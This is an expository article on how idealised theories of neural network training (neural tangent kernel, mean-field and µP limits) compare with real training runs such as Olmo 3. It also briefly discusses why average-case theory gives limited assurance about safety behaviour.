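# Limits of Idealised Theoretical Analyses of Neural Network Training

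## What theories of training leave out, and what it means for a result to carry over

Theories of neural network training describe mathematically how a network changes as it learns from data. A real training run involves billions of interacting numbers, so theorists usually study an idealised run that takes some quantity to a limit, such as infinitely wide layers or infinitely small update steps. This makes the equations simple enough to solve. No real run reaches these limits, so researchers need both mathematics and experiment to find out whether a conclusion proved for the idealised run also holds for networks used in practice.

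### A training run

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output. The parameters θ, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The function is a chain of layers, each of which typically multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. A layer's outputs are called its activations. A layer's width, written n, is the number of units in it, and the network's depth is the number of layers. Olmo 3 32B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI with about 32 billion parameters, has 64 layers and a hidden size of 5,120, according to the *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B*.

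The loss, L(θ), measures how badly the network does on its data. For numerical targets, a common choice is squared error, (f(x; θ) − y)², averaged over the examples. Language models use cross-entropy instead. The model produces a number, called a logit, for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next, and the softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one quarter, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. The loss approaches zero only as the gap between the right logit and the others grows without bound. Squared error can reach zero with finite outputs, and many exact results cover only squared error.

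The weights start as random draws, often from a normal distribution centred on zero. Gradient descent then repeats a single update:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, so subtracting a small multiple η of it from the parameters lowers the loss. η is called the learning rate. Computing the gradient on all the data at every step would take too much computation, so practitioners estimate it at each step from a new mini-batch, a small sample of examples. An epoch is one pass through the dataset.

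Most language-model runs also replace the plain gradient step with an optimiser such as Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. It moves the parameter by η times the average gradient divided by the square root of the average squared gradient, so parameters with consistently small gradients still move appreciably. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

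*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a full run of this kind. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, the 32B model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, or just under 700,000 updates. The learning rate rose to a peak of 6 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 updates, then declined along a cosine curve. The team had planned one epoch of 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped early.

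Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, followed two shorter stages on more specialised data and longer documents. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers that the model generates. Training details differ between stages. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), for example, the models saw their pretraining data once and their fine-tuning data three times, and only the response tokens counted towards the loss during fine-tuning.

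Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing in training is hidden, since researchers know the update rule exactly and can record every weight at every step. The obstacle to a theory is that the updates are nonlinear, involve all the parameters at once, and depend on data that nobody can describe simply.

### What a limit removes

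A limit is the value that one quantity approaches as another grows or shrinks without bound. The standard comparison is with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which describes real amounts of gas accurately. Similarly, in a wide layer, the average of n independent random contributions strays from its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√n, which is 10 per cent of the spread of a single contribution at n = 100 and 1.4 per cent at n = 5,120. But training makes the units depend on one another, so this rule is safe only for the initial weights, and theorists have to work out the later error separately.

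A limit alone gives no estimate of the error for a particular finite network. Estimating that error requires a rate, such as C/n, and some idea of the constant C. The limit must also suit the case being studied. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher's commentary on the work of Simon and colleagues, illustrates this with an object falling through air. Drag becomes negligible as the object's density goes to infinity and dominates as its density goes to zero. Both limits are correct, but only the high-density limit is useful for predicting how a rock falls.

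Theories of infinitely wide networks require a similar choice about how the output weights scale with the width n. If the weights shrink as 1/√n, the hidden activations barely change during training, and a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel, governs all learning. If they shrink as 1/n, the activations keep changing, and the maximal update parameterisation (µP) extends that behaviour to deep networks.

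The table sets the main limits beside the values for Olmo 3 32B.

| Quantity | Olmo 3 32B | Idealised value | What drops out of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Hidden size 5,120 | Infinite | Random differences between networks with different initial weights; under some scaling rules, all change in hidden activations |
| Depth | 64 layers | Infinite, each layer's effect shrinking to match | The jump from one layer to the next |
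| Learning rate | Peak of 6 × 10⁻⁴ | Zero, with more steps to compensate (gradient flow) | Overshooting and oscillation |
| Batch size | About 8 million tokens | Infinite | Sampling noise and the effect of data order |
| Training time | 5.5 trillion tokens | Infinite | The stopping point, and anything the network has only half learned by then |

The last row has a further complication. Simon and colleagues note that with very little weight decay and unlimited time, training first minimises the loss and then moves towards the solution with the smallest weights among those with that loss. A run that stops at a fixed token budget may not get that far.

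When a theory takes several limits, their order can also matter. For example, if n is the width and d is the number of training examples, n/(n + d) tends to 1 when n grows first, to 0 when d grows first, and to 1/(1 + c) when both grow with d = cn. Many quantities in learning theory depend on such ratios. A theory that holds the dataset fixed while the number of parameters goes to infinity describes a network that can fit every example perfectly, and according to Simon and colleagues it fails to capture how loss improves with model size. Olmo 3 32B was trained on roughly 170 tokens per parameter, which is far from that limit.

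### The Discretization Hypothesis

Much of this work rests on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to models of infinite size. They compare this to solving a differential equation numerically, where an engineer divides space and time into a grid and a finer grid gives a smaller error. Width and depth would take the place of space and time, and the learning rate, batch size and dataset size might also fit the analogy. On this view, finite size typically makes a network perform worse, and builders accept that to save data, time, memory and compute.

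Simon and colleagues also say that the hypothesis would be falsified if someone showed that finite-size effects bring a general benefit that cannot be had in any other way. They write that the hypothesis has "yet to be made precise or proven", and they list it among ten open directions for the field.

*The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) proves a result of this kind for residual networks, in which every layer adds a small correction to a running signal. With L layers and M hidden units in each, the network's distance from the infinite model is at most the sum of two errors. The first is of order 1/L and comes from following a smooth curve in short straight steps. The second is a sampling error of order α/√(ML), where α is a variance term. Quadrupling the depth therefore divides the first error by four and halves the second.

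An earlier bound, of order 1/L + 1/√M, required many layers and wide ones. Chizat showed that depth alone is enough, and illustrated the convergence with a single hidden unit per layer. Unlike a bare limit, this kind of result includes a convergence rate, but its constants are unspecified, so we can't calculate the error for a language model from its dimensions alone.

The proposed test would make the hypothesis hard to falsify. Even if mini-batch noise turned out to help networks generalise, a defender could reply that a noise-free run with a suitable penalty added to the loss would do equally well. This reply has some precedent. Simon and colleagues cite Cohen and colleagues (2025), who found that gradient flow with a penalty on the curvature of the loss closely tracks full-batch training with finite steps. Even a proof of the hypothesis might leave open much of what a safety researcher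 wants to know, because the hypothesis concerns performance, and two networks with the same test loss can still respond differently to a particular prompt.

### Three strengths of agreement

A theoretical conclusion carries over when it also holds in a practical training run, to a stated accuracy. How useful this is depends on exactly what matches between the theory and the run.

In the best case, a theory's predictions match the measurements. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes training networks of width 64, 128, 256 and 512 to learn a simple polynomial of points on a sphere in five-dimensional space. The experimenters compared each network's predictions during training with those of the corresponding infinite-width kernel model. Across five runs, the gap between the two sets of predictions shrank as width increased, apart from a short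 initial phase, and the test errors of the wider networks approached that of the kernel model. This is good evidence for the theory in its own setting, but the inputs had five coordinates and the experimenters wrote the target function themselves.

More often, a theory correctly predicts an exponent or a ranking but not the actual value. Under the linear scaling rule for plain mini-batch gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the path of training nearly unchanged. For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, theorists have argued for square-root scaling instead, so that doubling the batch size calls for a learning rate 1.41 times as large. Neither rule gives the learning rate to start from. µP similarly predicts a ranking, in that the learning rate that works best on a narrow network should remain close to the best on a wide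 one.

Engineers do use such rules. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) documents a run with AdamW in which the batch grew in stages from about 1 million to 24 million tokens. At each stage, the team multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch grew, for a combined increase of about 4.9 times. Using the rule in a run is weaker evidence for it than a test, which would need parallel runs with other exponents.

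Comparisons between finished models rarely show whether a theoretical result carries over to practice. Olmo 3 32B had twice the batch size and twice the peak learning rate of Olmo 3 7B, whereas the square-root rule alone would give a learning rate only 1.41 times as high. But the larger model is also wider and deeper, so this comparison is not evidence for or against the rule.

Sometimes only the mechanism a result describes carries over to real networks. A deep linear network is a chain of weight matrices with no nonlinear functions between them, so it can compute only linear functions. Its loss curve can't be used to estimate a language model's. But theorists can solve its training exactly under gradient flow with specially chosen initial weights, and in that solution the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later. Ordinary nonlinear networks also often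 learn simple functions before complex ones. Based on this result, a developer could reasonably watch for staged learning, but could not predict when a given stage will arrive.

### Averages, single inputs and safety

Test loss is an average over many inputs, and Simon and colleagues say explicitly that the theory they have in mind mainly describes aggregate statistics and average cases. An average can hide a large change on a rare input. Suppose a model's mean loss is 2, and a change in training raises the loss by 5 on one prompt in ten thousand. The mean rises by only 0.0005, while a theory accurate to one per cent can be off by 0.02, which is forty times as much. If the affected prompt is a request for help with a weapon, the change may matter more than anything else about the run. Many theoretical results also average over random initial weights, but a developer releases one particular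 network.

*Quick paper review*, a response to Simon and colleagues on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, makes a similar complaint. The reviewer sees no hope that such a theory will reveal the algorithms inside any particular network, let alone serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. The reviewer also finds little practical benefit so far beyond rules for scaling settings such as the learning rate, and argues that people could have found those rules by experiment or with toy models. Simon and colleagues answer this kind of criticism by saying that partial theories of small pieces of the system are already useful. The square-root rule supports that narrow point, but it concerns training efficiency and has no direct connection to what the trained model will refuse to do.

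The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has made the gap between theory and practice a research topic. Its *Learning Theory* agenda describes a significant gap between typical training setups and their theoretical models. AISI asks researchers either to provide reasonable assurance that the gaps don't matter or to develop a good theoretical understanding of them. Examples include whether mini-batch noise is essential for exploration or just a computational convenience, what momentum (the running average of gradients, as in Adam) does, and why some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others.

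The worry behind the request is that training runs with identical architectures can produce qualitatively different models. Some networks memorise while others generalise, and AISI raises the possibility that some will use tools harmlessly while others develop deceptive tendencies. If the learning-rate schedule or the order of the data determines the outcome, a theory that omits both cannot predict it. AISI adds that safety arguments based on average behaviour give little assurance when an attacker can push a model into rare but unsafe states.

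An experimenter can look for assurance that an omitted factor does not matter by training with and without it and measuring the behaviour of interest. Finding no effect on test loss would not settle whether the factor affects refusals. Understanding the effect requires a corrected theory that predicts its size before the training run.

AISI observes that most AI companies try to keep their models safe by fine-tuning them to follow human preferences. Ettinger and colleagues describe the theory of post-training, which includes this fine-tuning, as less developed, particularly for reinforcement learning. There, the data shift as the model changes. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times to find settings that worked, and tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning alone.

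## Infinite width with fixed features

When a network's output is scaled by 1/√n, where n is the network's width, its predictions at infinite width follow a linear differential equation that can be solved exactly. This training is governed by a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. A kernel takes two inputs and returns a number that measures how similar they are. Training in which the NTK stays fixed is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. Simon and colleagues list kernel regression among the exactly solvable settings of deep learning, and give the harmonic oscillator as a counterpart in physics.

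### Why the weights barely move and the output does

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j · x)

Unit j has an input weight vector w_j and an output weight a_j. The function σ is smooth, such as tanh, and all the weights start as independent random draws of order one. The terms partly cancel, so their sum is typically of size √n, and the factor 1/√n makes the output order one.

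The gradients of the output carry the same factor:

∂f/∂a_j = σ(w_j · x)/√n  and  ∂f/∂w_j = a_j σ′(w_j · x) x/√n

Under gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps, each weight therefore moves by order 1/√n in the time it takes to fit the data. With n = 10,000, a weight of size 1 moves by about 0.01. The gradient of the output with respect to that weight is also about 0.01, so this movement changes the output by about 0.0001. The changes from all 10,000 units have the same sign, so they add up to about 1. Random movements of the same size would mostly cancel and change the output by only about 0.01.

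To follow the outputs instead of the weights, take m training examples with targets y_i, write u_i for the network's output on example i, and let the loss be ½ Σ_i (u_i − y_i)². The chain rule gives

du_i/dt = −Σ_k K(x_i, x_k)(u_k − y_k),  where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K is the NTK. It is large when two examples push the parameters in the same direction, so that training on one also changes the output on the other. For this network it equals

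K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ_j [σ(w_j · x) σ(w_j · x′) + a_j² σ′(w_j · x) σ′(w_j · x′) x · x′]

The kernel is an average over n independent units. At the start of training it differs from its expected value by order 1/√n, so at infinite width every random draw of the weights gives the same kernel. Training hardly changes the kernel, because each term shifts by order 1/√n and averaging the terms doesn't make the shift any larger. The output can still change because its sum over units is scaled by 1/√n, while the kernel's is scaled by 1/n.

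This argument is circular because the weights stay near their starting values only if the errors shrink quickly, and the errors are sure to shrink quickly only if the kernel stays near its starting value. Proofs avoid the circularity by considering the first moment the kernel could have moved too far and showing that the weights can't have moved far enough by then.

### The exact solution

With K constant, the equation for the vector of outputs u is linear, and its solution is

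u(t) − y = exp(−Kt)(u(0) − y)

Each eigenvector of the matrix K is a pattern of errors across the training examples that keeps its shape as it shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the rate at which it shrinks. Suppose there are two training examples, and K is 1.05 for each example with itself and 0.95 between them. The eigenvalues are 2, for errors that are equal on both examples, and 0.1, for errors that are equal and opposite. At t = 5, the first pattern has shrunk to exp(−10), or about 0.00005, of its starting size, and the second only to exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The second pattern takes until t = 100 to shrink as much as the first.

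Now suppose the network starts with an error of 1 on the first example and 0 on the second. By t = 5 the errors are about 0.30 and −0.30. The network has learned what the examples have in common but not yet how to tell them apart. Its prediction on the second example is therefore worse than at the start.

The formula also gives the shape of a learning curve. If the eigenvalues fall off as a power law, λ_i = i^(−α), then by time t the network has learned roughly the first t^(1/α) patterns, those with λ_i t > 1. With α = 2, for example, it must train four times as long to learn twice as many patterns. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) found in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* that the smaller eigenvalues of infinite-width kernels on image data follow power laws.

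For an input x outside the training set, let k(x) be the list of kernel values between x and the training examples. The prediction at time t is

f(x, t) = f(x, 0) + k(x) K⁻¹ (I − exp(−Kt)) (y − u(0))

As t grows, this approaches ordinary kernel regression, plus a term that depends on the network's random initial outputs. Over many random initialisations, the predictions at any moment follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and variance. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) proves that the squared Wasserstein distance between the real distribution of outputs and the Gaussian one is of order (log n)/n. This distance measures how far one would have to move the first distribution to turn it into the second. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats the fixed kernel as a first approximation,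 and its later chapters add corrections in powers of 1/n.

### What the solution assumes

The factor 1/√n is a large part of why training becomes linear in very wide networks. Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach showed in 2019 that lazy training comes from the scale of the output and does not need infinite width. If a smooth model's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, the original model has to change by only about 1/α to fit targets of order one. Its parameters therefore move by about 1/α, and its gradients hardly change. Training becomes linear as α grows, whatever the width. Dividing a network's output by √n instead of n makes the output √n times as large, so widening the network also raises α.

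The derivation also holds the dataset and the depth fixed while the width grows, whereas developers of language models increase all three together. Proofs typically need a width that grows as a power of the number of training examples. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) cites one analysis in which the required width also grows as the sixth power of the depth, so doubling the number of layers requires 64 times the width.

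The steps must also be small. With a finite learning rate η, each step multiplies an error pattern by 1 − ηλ, so the linear model diverges once ηλ exceeds 2. In the example above, that happens when η exceeds 1. The exponential formula also holds only for squared error. With cross-entropy, the kernel can still be constant, but the equation for the outputs is nonlinear and has no such simple solution. Finally, K must have no zero eigenvalues, or some error patterns would never shrink.

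The infinite-width limit has an exact solution, but the network learns no features in it. Training changes the input to each hidden unit by order 1/√n, so at infinite width the hidden layer computes the same random functions after training as before, and only the way the network combines them changes.

### How wide is wide enough for a proof

*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, November 2026) proves the result for a two-layer network and gives numerical values for the width the argument requires. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem states that, with high probability over the initial weights, gradient flow exists, is unique, and reduces the squared training error at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t/2), where λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel. The only assumptions about the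 data are that the inputs are bounded and λ₀ is positive.

For tanh networks with 16 training inputs in eight dimensions, the theorem requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons. With 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, it requires between 1.0 × 10¹⁶ and 5.5 × 10¹⁶. The smallest of these widths is about 500 billion times the hidden size of Olmo 3 32B. Almost all of the requirement comes from keeping the kernel nearly constant during training, which takes a width of order m⁴/λ₀⁴. Making the initial kernel close to its expected value takes only hundreds of millions of neurons. Zhu estimates that, at a target accuracy of 0.3, a sharper inequality would reduce this smaller width by a factor of 36 to 121.

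These widths are sufficient for the proof, but a much narrower network may still behave like its kernel. The polynomial-fitting networks of the previous section approached their kernel at widths of a few hundred, trillions of times smaller than the widths in Zhu's theorem. However, the audit shows that the theorem does not guarantee kernel behaviour for any network that people train. The theorem also excludes ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because the proof requires a smooth σ.

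Writing the proof for a computer also exposed a gap. In the version first submitted for review, Zhu assumed the bound on how far each neuron moves, and the published version derives it.

### Kernels against trained networks

Lee and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of infinite-width kernels and finite networks, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Their fully connected networks had three layers of width 2,048. Their convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, had eight layers of 512 channels. One convolutional design flattened its final layer into a list of numbers, and the other averaged that layer over positions (pooling).

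In the base case, they trained with squared error, a small constant learning rate and no weight decay, to match the theory as closely as possible. For the infinite networks, they computed the kernel on the whole dataset and solved the regression exactly. Computing the kernel took about 1,200 GPU-hours for the pooled design. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard weight scaling.

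| Architecture | One finite network | Average of 64 networks | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 56.7 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.3 | 84.1 | 77.0 |

For the first two designs, the kernel does much better than a single network and about as well as an average of 64 networks. This suggests that a single network falls short mainly because of its random initial weights, whose effect averaging cancels out. Even a single pooled network beats its kernel, so something in its training gives it an advantage that the fixed kernel lacks. The comparison slightly favours the kernels, since Lee and colleagues tuned a regularisation penalty for them and used none for the base networks. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that a kernel and a network get the same images right.

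The match breaks down under ordinary training practices. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the penalty in kernel regression in effect pulls them towards their initial values, so the two lead to different solutions. For the flattened convolutional network under the NTK's own scaling, weight decay combined with early stopping raised accuracy from 60.7 to 75.9 per cent, well above the kernel's 66.8. Large learning rates raised accuracy by one or two percentage points for most networks, and by about five for the flattened network under standard scaling.

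*The large learning rate phase of deep learning (2020)* offers a reason for the second effect. Finite networks often train at learning rates that would make the linear model diverge, because they can move to a region where the loss curves less sharply. A linear model can't do this because the curvature of its loss is fixed. The paper argues that the lower curvature may partly explain why real networks outperform their kernels.

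Lee and colleagues also found that the infinite-width limit can remove a property designers built into a network. A convolutional network without pooling applies the same filters everywhere, which ought to help it recognise an object that has shifted. At infinite width, this weight sharing provably has no effect on the outputs. In their tests, a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy on shifted images as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrower one trained with weight decay lost it much more slowly. The theory was therefore right about the wide network, but a developer who applied it to the narrower one would have misjudged how that network handles unfamiliar images.

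### Three uses of the theory

Wenger and colleagues asked whether the kernel regime is a useful guide to optimisation, uncertainty and continual learning. In theory, natural gradient descent, which uses the curvature of the problem to choose its steps, converges quickly if the kernel has no zero eigenvalues and the gradients stay nearly constant around the starting point. The first condition held at modest widths, around 500 in the synthetic problems, but the second failed at every width they tried, even for a two-layer network with 16 training points and up to 10⁷ units. For a standard image network trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the measure of gradient change was many orders of magnitude above the theoretical limit. These conditions are sufficient for fast convergence but may not be necessary, so the failure of the second removes the guarantee but doesn't show that the method is slow.

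The uncertainty test used bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward for that choice. The algorithm scores each action by its predicted reward plus a multiple of the uncertainty of that prediction, and NTK theory supplies a formula for the multiple. The formula gave values so large that the algorithm explored almost all the time. It ranked second to last, above random choice, and often did no better than random choice. Widening the network from 100 to 1,024 units made no visible difference. A small constant multiple worked best, though nobody could have known which constant to use in advance. Estimating the scale of the uncertainty from the data as they arrived worked nearly as well.

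Continual learning means training a network on one task after another, which often makes it forget the earlier ones. If the weights barely move, a wide network should forget less. This held for two-layer networks learning to classify rotated handwritten digits, where both forgetting and relative weight movement fell as width grew. For deeper image networks, forgetting fell with width only when Wenger and colleagues stopped training early, and then largely because the networks had learned each task less well. After full training, extra width didn't reduce forgetting, and the weights still moved a long way.

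In these results, networks of practical width do not reach the kernel regime. Wenger and colleagues did not test µP or other scaling rules, and they say their results don't rule out a good theory of wide networks under a different scaling rule. But the forgetting result is a reason to doubt that width alone will preserve a model's safety training through later fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning as a nearly linear process

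The theory is more likely to hold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and often changes them only slightly, so a linear model built on the pretrained network's gradients might describe it well, even though a long, nonlinear training run produced those weights. The NTK has the same formula as before, with the gradients taken at the pretrained weights.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuning behaves like a kernel method in RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, and repeated each task with five random samples. They counted a run as kernel behaviour if a linear approximation described the change in the outputs and the gradients stayed close to their values before fine-tuning. The kernel solved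 12 of the 14 tasks about as well as fine-tuning did, and in 8 of them fine-tuning consistently showed kernel behaviour.

Adding "It was ___" to a film review, to be completed with "great" or "terrible", turns classification into the kind of problem the model was pretrained on. Without a prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3. To explain this, Malladi and colleagues prove that if a wide enough pretrained model already solves the prompted task almost perfectly, fine-tuning changes it so little that the change is nearly linear. On one sentiment task with 16 examples per label, the kernel scored 88.3 per cent and fine-tuning 89.0. On a question-sorting task whose prompt was just a colon, the scores were 56.0 and 80.3.

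Malladi and colleagues used loose thresholds, which they acknowledge by urging readers to look at the underlying data. A linear model passed if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The kernel counted as fixed if its entries changed by less than 2.0 on a relative scale, so a kernel whose entries all doubled would pass. The learning rate also mattered. On a news-sorting task, the kernel worked well, but fine-tuning with Adam at the best-scoring learning rate left the kernel regime.

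In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked the kernels of two larger models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, while fine-tuning them to judge the sentiment of financial text. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The kernel's overall size changed, but its direction hardly did, with a cosine similarity to the initial kernel above 0.99. They then used the initial kernel to choose general training examples that would help with a specialised subject. Training on those examples together with the specialised data raised Llama's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 from the specialised data alone.

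A cosine of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the largest eigenvalues dominate it. In the earlier example, raising the small eigenvalue from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the slow error pattern shrink three times as fast, yet the cosine between the old and new kernels is still 0.995. At a cosine of 0.99, Wang and colleagues' bound on the error of the fixed-kernel approximation allows a disturbance of up to 14 per cent of the maximum driving force at each moment. The approximation may be accurate enough to rank training examples but not to predict the model's outputs.

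Developers can also make fine-tuning more linear on purpose. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that much earlier work assumed fine-tuned models would stay close to their starting point. They add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the vector of pretrained weights. Their bound on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off at a constant divided by λ with it. Even with the penalty, their bound on the gap between the outputs of the real and linear models grows with time, and too strong a penalty stops the model from learning the task.

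If fine-tuning were reliably linear, a developer could estimate its effect on any prompt before training by adding up the kernel values between that prompt and each training example, weighted by the errors on those examples. This would help check whether a harmless-looking dataset will weaken a model's refusals. But most published tests of linearity cover short runs on classification tasks, and a linear model that recovers half of the accuracy gain could still miss a change in refusals entirely.

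## Infinite width with changing features

Dividing a network's output by √n leads to the fixed kernel of the previous section. Dividing by n instead, and raising the learning rate to match, gives a different infinite-width limit in which every unit keeps changing during training. For a network with one hidden layer, researchers call this the mean-field limit. The maximal update parameterisation (µP) extends this limit to deep networks, and engineers use µP to choose learning rates for large models.

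### Mean-field networks

The network from the previous section becomes

f(x) = (1/n) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j · x)

The gradient of the output with respect to each weight is now of order 1/n. Multiplying the learning rate by n cancels this factor, so each weight moves by order one in the time it takes to fit the data. With n = 10,000, a weight of size 1 moves by about 1, compared with about 0.01 in the kernel regime. For squared error on m examples, gradient flow moves the input weights according to

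dw_j/dt = −Σ_i (u_i − y_i) a_j σ′(w_j · x_i) x_i

Here u_i and y_i are the outputs and targets, as before. The units influence one another only through the outputs, and each output is an average over all n units. In a very wide network no single unit affects that average much, so each unit moves as if in a shared external field. The term "mean field", which comes from physics, refers to this shared field. The limit describes how the distribution of weights across units changes over time.

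Once the raised learning rate is included, the kernel is the same average over units as before. But the weights in it now change by order one, so the kernel changes too. The equation for the outputs is therefore no longer linear, and the exact solution exp(−Kt) no longer applies.

The network's initial output also vanishes in this limit, because the initial sum over units is of order √n and dividing it by n leaves an output of order 1/√n. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, prove that, within the family of scaling rules they study, every infinite-width limit that learns features starts with an output of zero.

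### Deep networks and µP

The 1/n scaling doesn't apply directly to deeper networks. A hidden layer multiplies n activations by an n × n matrix of weights. If the random initial weights are of order 1/n, each such layer shrinks the signal by a factor of √n, and Yang and Hu note that the network then never leaves its starting function. The initial hidden weights must be of order 1/√n, but the changes to them must be much smaller.

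To see why, write h = Wx for the layer's output before the nonlinear function, W₀ for its initial weights, and ΔW and Δx for the changes in its weights and inputs since the start. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, split the change in h into two parts:

Δh = ΔW x + W₀ Δx

The effective update, ΔW x, comes from the change in the layer's own weights. The propagating update, W₀ Δx, passes on changes from earlier layers.

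The size of each part depends on alignment, meaning how far the weights and activations point in the same direction. Each entry of a product such as ΔW x is a sum of n terms, which grows like √n if the terms have independent random signs and like n if they mostly agree in sign. The initial weights are independent of the data, so W₀x grows like √n. The updates depend on the data. For a single training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is b xᵀ, where b is the gradient with respect to h. One step therefore contributes −η b (x · x) to ΔW x, and x · x grows like n because it is a sum of n squares.

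With n = 10,000, the initial hidden weights are about 0.01 in size and µP allows updates of about 0.0001. Both contribute about 1 to each entry of h, so changing individual weights by one per cent is enough to substantially change what the layer computes.

The output layer needs a further correction. Gradients reach the earlier layers through the output weights, so training pushes the last hidden activations in the direction of those weights. This aligns W₀ with Δx. Under standard initialisation the output weights are of order 1/√n, so the propagating update would grow like n × 1/√n = √n. µP removes this growth by starting the output weights at order 1/n. The table gives the full rule, omitting constants that don't depend on width.

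| Layer | Initial weights, standard | Initial weights, µP | µP learning rate, plain gradient descent | µP learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | n | 1 |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1 | 1/n |
| Output | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |

Adam's column is simpler because Adam divides out the gradient's size, so the learning rate sets the size of each update. With one hidden layer, µP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

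Yang and Hu also consider every rule that scales initial weights and learning rates by powers of the width n, excluding those under which training blows up or never changes the output. They prove that, in the infinite-width limit, each remaining rule either changes the last hidden activations by order one or trains the network as a kernel method, but not both. The theorem holds for a fixed number of training steps as the width grows. *Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) extends this division to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, for which a nonlinear counterpart replaces the kernel regime.

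The division matters for any model that developers pretrain and then adapt. In the kernel limit, hidden features stay random, so pretraining learns no features that later training can use. Yang and Hu showed this with Word2Vec, an early method for learning a vector for each word from text. Under the NTK scaling, the vectors for American cities and states looked random, while under µP the two groups separated as width increased. The infinite-width µP network did better on word analogies than both the kernel and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they grew wider. Haas and colleagues cite later work, including a study by Vyas and colleagues, in which finite µP networks stayed close to their infinite-width limit over long training runs.

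### Tuning a small model for a large one

If µP makes training look the same at every width, the best learning rate should also be the same. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a procedure called µTransfer, in which a developer tunes the settings on a small model and uses them unchanged on a large one. Its experiments cover machine translation, image classification and language-model pretraining.

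Later results are more mixed. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research indicating that µTransfer works mainly early in training, and that extending it to later stages requires adjusting the weight decay.

µP is also not the only rule that allows transfer. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, trained tens of thousands of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with widths from 128 to 16,384 and up to 26.8 billion parameters. They gave each type of layer its own learning rate and tuned the constants on a model of width 1,024. With Adam, they then fitted a power law to the best overall rate at each width. An exponent of zero would mean perfect transfer, and they found −0.05 for standard initialisation, −0.02 for the NTK scaling and −0.06 for µP. At −0.06, a 16-fold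 wider network needs a rate only about 15 per cent lower.

The mean-field scaling is equivalent to µP in theory, but it had an exponent of 0.26, so the best learning rate would roughly double over the same range. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to epsilon, a small constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Gradients under the mean-field scaling become so small that epsilon is no longer negligible.

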